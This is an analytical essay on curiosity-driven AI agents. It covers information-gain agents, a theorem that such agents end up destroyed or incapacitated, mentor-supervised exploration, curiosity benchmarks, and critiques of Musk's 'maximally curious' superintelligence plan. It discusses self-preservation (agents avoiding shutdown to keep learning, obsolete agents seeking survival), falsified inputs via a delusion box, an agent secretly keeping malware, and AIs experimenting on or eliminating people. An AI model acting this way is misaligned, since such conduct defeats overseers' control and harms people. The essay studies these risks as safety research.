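Some theorists have studied an agent with no task at all. Laurent Orseau proposed such knowledge-seeking agents in 2011, and in 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter published a version for environments with random outcomes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe the 2013 agent as one that maximises its expected information gain about which environment it is in. Write $w(\nu\mid h_t)$ for the probability it gives to environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$. It chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

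$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(w(\nu\mid h_{t+m})\,\|\,w(\nu\mid h_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $m$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. VIME, the method described in the section on reinforcement learning, rewards the same kind of change in belief, but only as a bonus for each step.

An agent that seeks information gain doesn't get stuck watching random events the way an agent that seeks surprise does (the noisy-TV problem), because it learns nothing from a coin toss once it knows the odds. The total information it can expect to gain is also limited to the entropy of its starting belief. If that entropy is 10 bits, it can expect to run at most 100 experiments with an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more each.

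A knowledge-seeker's one reason to be careful is that it learns nothing after it is destroyed. Suppose an experiment would teach it 3 bits but has a 20% chance of destroying it, and it could learn another 17 bits safely. Running the experiment first gives an expected total of 3 + 0.8 × 17 = 16.6 bits, so it does better to skip the experiment and learn the 17. With only 10 other bits left to learn, running the experiment first gives an expected 11, so the agent takes the risk. It therefore gets more reckless as it runs out of things to learn. The calculation leaves out any damage that doesn't reduce the agent's own future learning, such as a flood in the building next door.

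### Falsified inputs

In 2011, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that would let an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. Amodei and colleagues discuss the box as a test for agents that cheat. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would use it to make its reward look high and would then ignore what happened outside. The box's usefulness to an agent depends on the agent's objective.

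| The agent is rewarded for | Best use of the box |
| --- | --- |
| High reward signals | Show the highest reward at every step |
| Surprise | Show random static |
| Correct predictions | Show the same picture forever |
| Information gain about the world | Leave the observations alone |

The last row follows from a basic result in information theory, that processing an observation cannot add information about what caused it. If a pressure gauge gives the robot 0.531 bits about a pipe, a box that replaces the reading with a fixed picture gives it 0 bits, and a box that rearranges the reading gives it at most 0.531. The robot may try the box to find out how it works, but after that the robot gains nothing by using it.

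This argument assumes that the agent's model of the world includes the box. An agent that mistook a faked reading for a real one would change its belief and count the change as learning. The insistent teacher in the section on training earned its certainty rewards in a similar way. An agent with a reason to keep its observations accurate could also still damage the things it observes.

### An agent that must try everything

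Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. In the technical term, the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They consider agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality, under which

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)\big] = 0$$

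with probability 1 in every environment $\nu$ whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)$ is the future reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same position. The guarantee sounds modest, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets it by doing as well as anything can at the bottom of a pit.

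"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves a result about agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in any computable environment. For any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either make the event happen or lose the ability to make it happen. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself ("incapacitated", in the paper's terms). A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a system that acts in the real world would have to lose many other abilities too.

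The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which is that no course of action leads to near-maximum reward forever. The paper calls this "No Heaven". The proof relies on the agent being unable to rule out such a heaven. Suppose the agent has pressed a button five times without benefit and never presses it again. Another possible environment matches the real one exactly, except that a sixth press brings maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, because it never makes the sixth press. In the second environment it would miss the maximum reward forever, which would break its guarantee, so it has to press again. The same argument applies after any number of presses without benefit.

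The argument covers any plan that a computer could follow, in any situation that keeps coming up, so the agent must keep trying dangerous plans too. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, and this approaches zero with further attempts. The theorem also covers any other event that the agent would observe, including an accident that injures someone. A weaker guarantee, which requires good performance only on average over time, leads to nearly the same conclusion.

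The theorem doesn't say how long any of this would take, and a practical system doesn't need to do well in every computable environment. An agent that weighs the cost of exploring can decide to stop. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always pays 0.5. A second button pays 1 from some unknown step onwards and 0 before that, with a 25% chance that it pays from the start and a 50% chance that it never will. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Trying the second button once at the start is worth

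$$0.25\times1 + 0.75\times0.9\times0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which beats the 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up on the button. It may be wrong, but the authors think this is reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and was bothered that he could never settle the question safely.

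### Exploring under a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step it either takes the action it thinks best or lets the mentor act and watches what happens. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more often it defers:

$$P(\text{defer}) = \sum_{m\ge 1}\,\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

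$V_{m,k}$ is the information that the agent expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. It includes information about the mentor's habits as well as the environment. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily the agent defers, and the fractions in front add up to 1. With $\eta=0.1$, an agent that expects 2 bits per step from the mentor for every $m$ defers on 20% of steps.

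The paper proves that the agent's probability of deferring to its mentor falls to zero, because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. It also proves that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the agent can do better because it isn't limited to copying. The paper tests the agent, Mentee, on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and higher than three agents with optimality guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor at only 6.7% of steps.

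Assuming that the mentor knows every trap is optimistic. The safety argument also covers only the steps at which the mentor acts, so Mentee could still enter a trap when it acts on its own best guess. If a person can recognise dangerous actions in advance, Cohen and colleagues prefer the simpler arrangement of letting the person veto them and otherwise leaving the agent alone. They argue for a mentor because people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only by never thinking to try them. A person might approve such a sequence without seeing the danger, but would be unlikely to carry it out unprompted.

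### Is active inference safer?

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes a general AI made of many language-model agents that choose plans by expected free energy, a score that combines information with preferred outcomes. One argument for its safety is that an agent that minimises surprise is naturally averse to risk, because it prefers a stable and predictable world. Another is that seeking information leads to more directed exploration than seeking novelty. The agents would also keep their beliefs and preferences in ordinary sentences that people could read and correct. Preferences would pass down a hierarchy with human values at the top, and an error in a lower agent could not spread without approval from a higher level.

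The claim about risk aversion depends on what the agent's preferences cover. A flooded basement adds to the risk term in expected free energy only if the agent has some preference about basements. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about objectives in general, noting that an objective that covers a single aspect of the environment gives no weight to the rest. Writing preferences in plain language makes omissions easier to spot, but people can still miss them.

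A more serious objection is that minimising expected free energy leads to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An agent that minimises expected free energy over its whole lifetime does better if it can predict further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. To do this it has to keep running, and it benefits from more computing power, better instruments and more control over its surroundings.

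Both an agent's preferences and the value of information can give it a reason to keep running. Suppose its preference distribution gives 99% to observing that it is running and 1% to being switched off. Being switched off then scores 4.6 nats worse, so the agent will avoid it unless it gains at least that much elsewhere. A designer could remove this penalty by giving both outcomes the same probability, but the agent would still learn nothing while off. If staying on would let it read the cue in the maze from the section on active inference, that information is worth 0.693 nats, so the agent would favour staying on. To cancel this, the designer would have to make being off preferable by more than the value of anything the agent could learn, and the agent might then switch itself off when people needed it.

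An active inference agent would not necessarily resist being switched off. The theory lets the designer choose how far ahead the agent plans, and an agent that looks only two steps ahead has little use for extra resources. The objection is strongest for the kind of system the safety proposal is about, which plans over long periods and keeps learning.

Wen expects instrumental convergence to appear, with agents learning to manage resources, form coalitions to share knowledge, protect their own stability and build reputations that help them bargain. Wen recommends watching for survival strategies among obsolete agents that face removal. As a safeguard, Wen proposes requiring agents to state such goals in readable language, with records that people can audit. Wen acknowledges that research on the internal workings of language models casts doubt on whether readable text makes a system transparent,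 and describes all the predictions as hypothetical. Wen reports no experiments, so the argument that the design is inherently safe depends on an untested safeguard against a danger the design is expected to create.

### Tests of curiosity in language models

The first tests measured whether models could find information, not whether they were inclined to look for it. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, put language-model agents in a Linux environment. In one task, the agent had to search the environment to answer questions about it. In the other, it explored freely, knowing that questions would come afterwards. The researchers varied the number of hints and gave each agent ten attempts at every setting.

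With the fewest hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.67 out of 1 on the six questions in the directed task, with scores from 0.3 to 0.9. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, averaged 0.20 on that task and only 0.03 on the free-exploration task, where it had to decide for itself what was worth knowing. Both models are now more than two years old. Fronsdal and Lindner included these tasks because gathering knowledge can be part of seeking power. But the instructions told the agents to explore, so high scores are evidence of how well a model can gather knowledge rather than of a drive to do so.

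Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, treat curiosity as a risk factor. They define it as a drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or the authorised scope. They measured it as one of five "misaligned motives" in 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken these.

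The curiosity score is the average of two test scores. The first is the share of 200 ambiguous requests to which the model responds with a clarifying question. The second is the share of 150 multiple-choice questions in which the model chooses exploring something unknown over safety. Curiosity scores were generally low, while many models scored around 0.5 or more for favouring AI over people and for sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety. Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers studied in more detail, scored no more than 0.3 for curiosity, so they did not include curiosity when they trained the model to correct its worst motives.

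The first test has little to do with exploring beyond an authorised scope. Asking what the user means is often the right response to an ambiguous request, and an assistant with no interest in information for its own sake would still ask, to give a better answer. CollabLLM, described in the section on training, counts it as an improvement when its model asks for clarification on more of the ambiguous questions, but on this test the same change would count as added risk. The test also contains no clear requests, so it can't identify a model that asks needlessly.

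This affects the overall risk score because Huang and colleagues average the five motives and multiply the result by scores for dangerous capabilities and for evading monitoring. Suppose those two scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If a model goes from never asking about ambiguous requests to always asking, its curiosity score rises by 0.5, its motive score by 0.1 and its overall risk score by 0.024. The 13 models' overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, so this change could account for about a fifth of that range.

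The second test is more relevant to harm because exploring has a downside in it. The choice is still hypothetical, though, and a model might choose to explore because it expects the information to be useful. Averaging the two scores hides the most important difference between models. A model that scores 0.6 for asking clarifying questions and 0 for exploring despite the downside gets the same 0.3 average as a model with those scores reversed, but only the second model is a reason for concern.

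Huang and colleagues also ran agents through longer scenarios, some of which they label as driven by curiosity. In one, an agent had to analyse a piece of malware and then destroy it, but its instructions told it to save the dangerous part in a hidden folder first. The agent secretly kept a copy, which suggests obedience to harmful instructions more than curiosity.

A test for a curiosity drive would need to remove other reasons for seeking information, as does the test for acting to learn that Amayuelas and colleagues proposed. To cover unauthorised exploration as well, testers could give an agent a task it can finish with what it already has, along with access to folders that are off limits and irrelevant to the task. They could then check whether the agent opens the more informative folders more often. The results so far suggest that the tested models had little tendency to explore when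 doing so meant giving something up, which is consistent with Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents often ignored useful files. These results are weaker evidence about agents that developers train with an explicit reward for information.

### Limits on exploration

Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn about dangers in a simulation, where it is safest to make mistakes, and then follow a more cautious policy in the real world. But a simulator contains only what its builders knew or guessed, so the agent can't use it to learn where they were wrong. A curious agent would find those gaps most informative once it left the simulator. Simulated people have the same weakness, as the results with user simulators in earlier sections showed.

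A second limit is to allow only actions that the agent can undo, such as deleting a file that has a backup. A drone high above the ground can experiment with its controls because it has time to recover. More generally, a designer can restrict an agent to a region where it can always get back to where it started. The environment is ergodic inside that region, so the agent can't get trapped while exploring. But it is hard to know where the region ends, because an agent needs a reliable model of an action to know that it can reverse it. Some actions that look harmless can't be undone. For example, an agent can't make someone forget a distressing question. One strict solution is to allow an action only if a trusted policy, or a person, has already taken it in the same situation.

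An agent can ask permission before taking actions that might be irreversible. Amodei and colleagues warn that there may be too many such actions for people to check, or that they may happen too fast, so the agent has to judge which ones are risky enough to raise. An agent that considers 1,000 exploratory actions a day, 20 of them dangerous, and recognises 95% of the dangerous ones will still take one dangerous action a day without asking. The agent also needs a safe way to wait for an answer, which is harder when it is flying a helicopter than when it is editing documents.

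The last option is to assign a penalty to harm and let the agent weigh it against what it would learn. Suppose an experiment yields 3 bits, worth 1 point each, and an accident would lose the agent 1,000 points. If the agent estimates the chance of an accident at 0.1%, it scores the experiment at 3 − 1 = 2 and goes ahead. If the true chance is 1%, the score should have been 3 − 10 = −7. The agent has almost no evidence for this estimate when it has never tried the action. It can allow for this by using the highest chance of an accident it considers plausible and rejecting experiments that then score below zero, though it will also reject some harmless ones.

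A designer who can't list every possible harm could instead penalise the agent's influence over its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues consider using empowerment, described in the section on reinforcement learning, to measure this influence, but they find that it reflects the agent's control more than the consequences of its actions. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes adds at most 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. An agent penalised for its influence might also break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Such penalties are therefore better suited to choosing among actions already known to be reversible or approved than to deciding whether an agent may take an irreversible one.

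## Whether a superintelligence driven by curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has proposed making a superintelligence safe by making it curious. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Musk prefers this plan to programming an AI with moral rules, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Scott Alexander quotes the proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk expected a "maximally curious" AI to favour humanity because he thinks a world with people in it is much more interesting than one without them. In a 2026 interview that Cockatoo transcribed, he still called being truth-seeking and curious the most important thing for AI safety.

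### The case for the proposal

Musk gave a fuller version of this argument to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Musk argues that an AI with that mission has to be curious and has to exist, so he expects it to want intelligence to survive and spread. It would also want to know how humanity will develop, which it couldn't learn if it wiped humanity out. He finds Mars boring compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks. He also argues that eliminating people would free only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose all the information associated with humanity. In an interview broadcast in October 2026, he said that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to several planets, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026).

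Musk doesn't expect people to control an AI with a million times their combined intelligence. He thinks they can only try to give it good values, and he says the result is uncertain.

The strongest part of the argument is that an AI would give up very little by sparing Earth. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose an AI already uses the rest, and each doubling of its resources would let it learn one more bit a day. Taking Earth's share too would let it learn less than a billionth of a bit more each day, so it would do better to leave Earth alone if it could learn even slightly more than that from people.

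The proposal works only if the AI values knowledge for its own sake (terminal curiosity), people stay interesting to it, and its interest leads it to protect them. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

### Whether training would produce the intended curiosity

Alexander doubts that developers could create a maximally curious AI even if they wanted to. Suppose they reward an AI for every action that looks curious, such as uncovering lost Mayan cities in Guatemala or sending probes to Neptune's icy moons. It might still learn a different goal, such as knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. It would explore while it was weak, but once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one would leave nothing to be unsure about. Tests on the weaker AI couldn't distinguish this goal from curiosity, since both would lead to the same behaviour.

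The section on training describes a small, real example of this problem, in which an AI teacher earned its reward for certainty by insisting on hands-on lessons. Researchers noticed this because they knew each simulated student's true type, but nobody has a similar label for a superintelligence's actual goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing against building superintelligence, point to xAI's own chatbot, Grok. Their *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It) describes what happened when xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing its instructions, then complained that the problem was in the underlying model. The episode shows that a developer can ask for truth-seeking and get something else. It is weaker evidence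 about a curiosity objective, because xAI changed Grok's written instructions rather than rewarding it for learning.

Musk fears that an AI trained to be good, rather than curious, could easily flip and do the opposite. This is called the Waluigi effect, after a video-game character's evil double. Alexander finds little evidence for it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Nazis, and he has never seen that training backfire. If the effect were real, it would also threaten Musk's plan, since a curious AI could flip into one that prefers moon rocks to people.

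Developers would also have less chance to practise with an AI driven by curiosity than with one that follows orders. An AI that follows orders is already useful for office work, so developers can find and fix its faults before anyone builds a superintelligence. Some researchers also hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to help make its successors safe, but Alexander points out that a maximally curious AI might find insects more interesting than that work.

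### Whether a capable mind needs curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, that the need to learn about the world to achieve anything would not necessarily, alone, make a superintelligence curious. They agree that it would investigate things, but it could do so by calculating the value of information, without enjoying or valuing the investigation itself.

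Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could learn when to investigate without feeling curious. They are answering the objection that nobody can calculate the value of an unexpected discovery, as when a curious person digs up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and finds treasure. An AI could learn from such cases that apparently pointless investigations are sometimes useful, and adopt a rule such as always checking strange noises but digging up odd patches of soil only when digging takes little effort. They compare adding a feeling of curiosity to this rule with taking a drug that makes a person love opening car doors. Opening the door is useful for getting into the car, but enjoying it wouldn't make anyone better at driving to the shops.

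A superintelligence that values discovery for its own sake and one that investigates only to serve another goal could behave alike for a long time and then diverge. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, and it would look extremely curious during that search. Once further trials stopped helping, it would use the remaining 99.9999999% of its resources to make the best cheesecake over and over. If such an AI studied people, it would stop as soon as the answers no longer helped with its goal.

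The essayist Gwern goes further in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* and argues that many AIs may have no use for curiosity at all. On this account, curiosity is useful only under certain conditions:

- The environment contains new things that the agent can learn from, but is not so unpredictable that learning is pointless.
- The agent can use what it learns to get more reward.
- It lives long enough to recover the cost of learning.
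- It can remember what it found out.

Each animal has to learn for itself. A kitten has to practise pouncing because it can't copy the skill from an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with a trained network and adjust to its new body within minutes. Robots can also pool their experience. If each of 1,000 copies commits to a different theory and acts on it until it succeeds or fails, a shared model can learn from all the results. The group explores thoroughly, even though each copy sticks to one theory instead of exploring as a curious animal would.

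Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects developers to build curiosity into AI agents because he thinks an agent that learns by reinforcement needs something like a curiosity drive to train successfully in a complex environment. Developers have already written such drives into reward functions for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, and much simpler animals than humans seem to have them too. Others who share this expectation argue, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that a finished superintelligence may be able to plan how to find useful information, but it first has to become that intelligent, and a curiosity reward is an effective way to train it to that point.

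The evidence so far supports parts of both views. In the nine-room maze described in the section on reinforcement learning, agents without a curiosity bonus never reached the goal. But language models have become very capable through training that usually includes no such bonus. Whether a superintelligence starts out with a curiosity drive may therefore depend on how developers train it.

It is also unclear whether the drive would last. Byrnes thinks developers could plausibly switch it off once the AI understood that information was useful, just as a person will read a very boring book because it helps with something they want. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI itself might replace the drive with a calculation of what information is useful, because that would waste less effort. This part of their argument is less convincing than the rest. They also argue that an AI that wants titanium cubes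 would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that truly valued discovery would refuse to stop valuing it. However, they say a purely instrumental approach is only the most likely outcome, and they accept that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop lasting instincts of its own.

Byrnes agrees with Musk that powerful AIs will probably be curious, but considers this dangerous. Curiosity could help an AI find a way to rescue someone from a burning house, but it could also make the AI hesitate because it wants to see how people behave when they are on fire. Byrnes wants an AI that seeks information only because it wants to help people.

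### What a curious AI would do with someone it understood

A curious AI may not stay curious about people. When Patel asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk replied that they were more interesting than rocks. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that maximises interest would instead compare people with everything else it could make from the same resources. Musk argued that many identical robots would be dull, but both Patel and Mowshowitz point out that the AI could make the robots different.

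"Interesting" also has several mathematical meanings that lead to different behaviour. Suppose an AI has watched someone choose between tea and coffee on 1,000 mornings. The AI began by treating every possible frequency of choosing tea as equally likely, and the person picked each drink about half the time, with no pattern. These choices are mathematically equivalent to the screen of cats and dogs in the section on reinforcement learning. The table shows the reward the AI would get under each meaning for watching one more morning.

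| The AI is rewarded for | Reward for one more morning | What it would prefer to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise | 1 bit | Watch a random-number generator with 1,024 equally likely results, for 10 bits |
| Information gain about the person's habits | 0.0007 bits | Study something it knows less about |
| Learning progress | 0.0014 bits | Study something it is still getting better at predicting |
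| Novelty, scored as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th visit | 0.03 | Visit someone or something new, for 1 |
| Information about today's choice | 1 bit | Watch the random-number generator, for 10 bits |

An AI that seeks surprise would never lose interest in this person, but it would prefer pure noise. Alexander similarly suggests that an AI might behave well in training and later replace people with random noise, because noise is more complex than people by some formal measures. An AI that seeks information gain or learning progress would ignore the noise once it knew the odds, but it would also lose interest in the person. Schmidhuber defines interestingness as the steepness of the learning curve, which also implies this loss of interest, because the curve flattens as the AI learns.

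The last row of the table is the closest to Musk's argument. An AI that wants to know what people are doing now, rather than only what they are like in general, always has something new to find out. However, the same reward applies to anything that changes, including the random numbers. To make the AI prefer people, a designer would have to specify curiosity about people in particular.

People are much more complicated than a series of coin tosses. They change their habits, have children and invent things, so a civilisation might supply new patterns for a very long time. This is a reasonable defence of Musk's claim, and nobody knows how long a superintelligence could keep learning from humanity. Alexander expects its interest to fade eventually, just as scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats returned to other experiments once they had seen what happened. An AI's tastes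 might also differ from ours. If it found fingerprints the most complex thing about people, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and take no interest in how people lived.

A goal of understanding the universe could be more dangerous to people if it rewarded certainty. Suppose an AI considers 1,024 futures for humanity equally likely, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. It could wait to see what happens, or wipe out humanity and be certain at once. If it were rewarded for certainty, it would earn the same 10 bits either way. Mowshowitz makes this point about Musk's question of where humanity will go, which is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". A reward for expected information gain doesn't have this particular fault, because an AI that planned to end humanity would already know the outcome and would learn nothing about humanity's future by carrying out the plan.

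### Whether interest would lead to protection

Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

An information-seeking AI might prefer to interfere with people because it can learn more that way than by watching them. Suppose one of 16 features of a town keeps its residents content, and the AI wants to know which. If it waits for one feature to disappear by chance, it learns an average of 0.337 bits from seeing whether the residents stay content. If it removes eight features at once, it learns 1 bit, but there is a 50% chance that it makes everyone miserable. The experiment is most informative when the AI is least sure whether it will do harm, and expected information gain includes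 no penalty for that harm.

The AI may not need living people. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, work out the basic principles and then run simulations that need little computing power, perhaps with simulated people as crude as the citizens in a city-building game. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

These objections limit what we can conclude from how little an AI would give up by sparing humanity. If extra resources are worth very little to it, it has little reason to destroy humanity for Earth's share of the sunlight. But it could use that share to run experiments on people instead of leaving them free. The calculation also assumed that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. If the AI's learning grew in proportion to its resources, people would have to be worth as much to it as the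 best other use of everything they consume.

Patel noted that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they aren't expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but chose to create protected zones for them. The comparison is doubtful evidence about curiosity, since people protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, and curiosity has led scientists to experiment on them. Musk added that he would tell Grok to remember its origins and expand human consciousness. This may be a sensible instruction, but it gives the AI a second goal, so any protection for people would not come from curiosity alone.

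Seeking truth doesn't by itself give a superintelligence a reason to protect people. Patel observed that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so a mind can be rigorous about physics without having good aims. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a political system will do physics within it. That explains why they worked for such governments, but not why a truth-seeking AI would care about people.

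### Predictions and values

Much of the dispute among Musk, Byrnes, Gwern, and Yudkowsky and Soares is over whether advanced AIs will value knowledge for its own sake. Experiments could provide some evidence. Researchers could train agents with a curiosity reward, offer them information that is useless for their task, and see whether they still seek it after the reward stops. They could also let the agents choose whether to keep the drive. Results from today's systems would show which outcomes occur in practice, though they might not carry over to a superintelligence.

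Even people who made the same predictions about a curious AI could disagree about how much it matters that humans survive, stay free or remain in charge. This is a question of value that no experiment on AI can answer. Someone who valued knowledge above all else could agree that a curious AI would experiment on people and still want to build it. Musk doesn't go that far. He told Patel that he is "very pro-human", but also that it is good for intelligence to continue to exist, and that this would ideally include humans. Mowshowitz objects that Musk is pro-human in theory but in practice is preparing for a future without people.

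Musk's reluctance to choose an AI's morality is also partly a value judgement, and Alexander has some sympathy with it, because giving an AI the values of a particular group of people in 2023 might prevent later moral progress. But choosing curiosity is still choosing the AI's goal, and it is harder to reverse than choosing obedience. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people, but an AI that cared only about curiosity would have no reason to obey. Although obedient AIs would give power to whoever controls them, Alexander hopes that many people would have them and use them for different purposes, so that no single goal would shape the future.

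Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who rejects the choice between these designs and calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence. In the 2023 discussion that Alexander quotes, Musk called a maximally curious AI the best AI safety idea he could come up with. But that is a reason to build one only if someone is going to build a superintelligence anyway.

Musk has also suggested that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (December 2026). This goal resembles empowerment, described in the section on reinforcement learning, but applies to people's options instead of the AI's own. It would give the AI a reason to protect people even after it had nothing left to learn from them. Developers would still have to define freedom, decide what to do when one person's freedom limits another's, and find a way to train the AI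 to pursue this goal.
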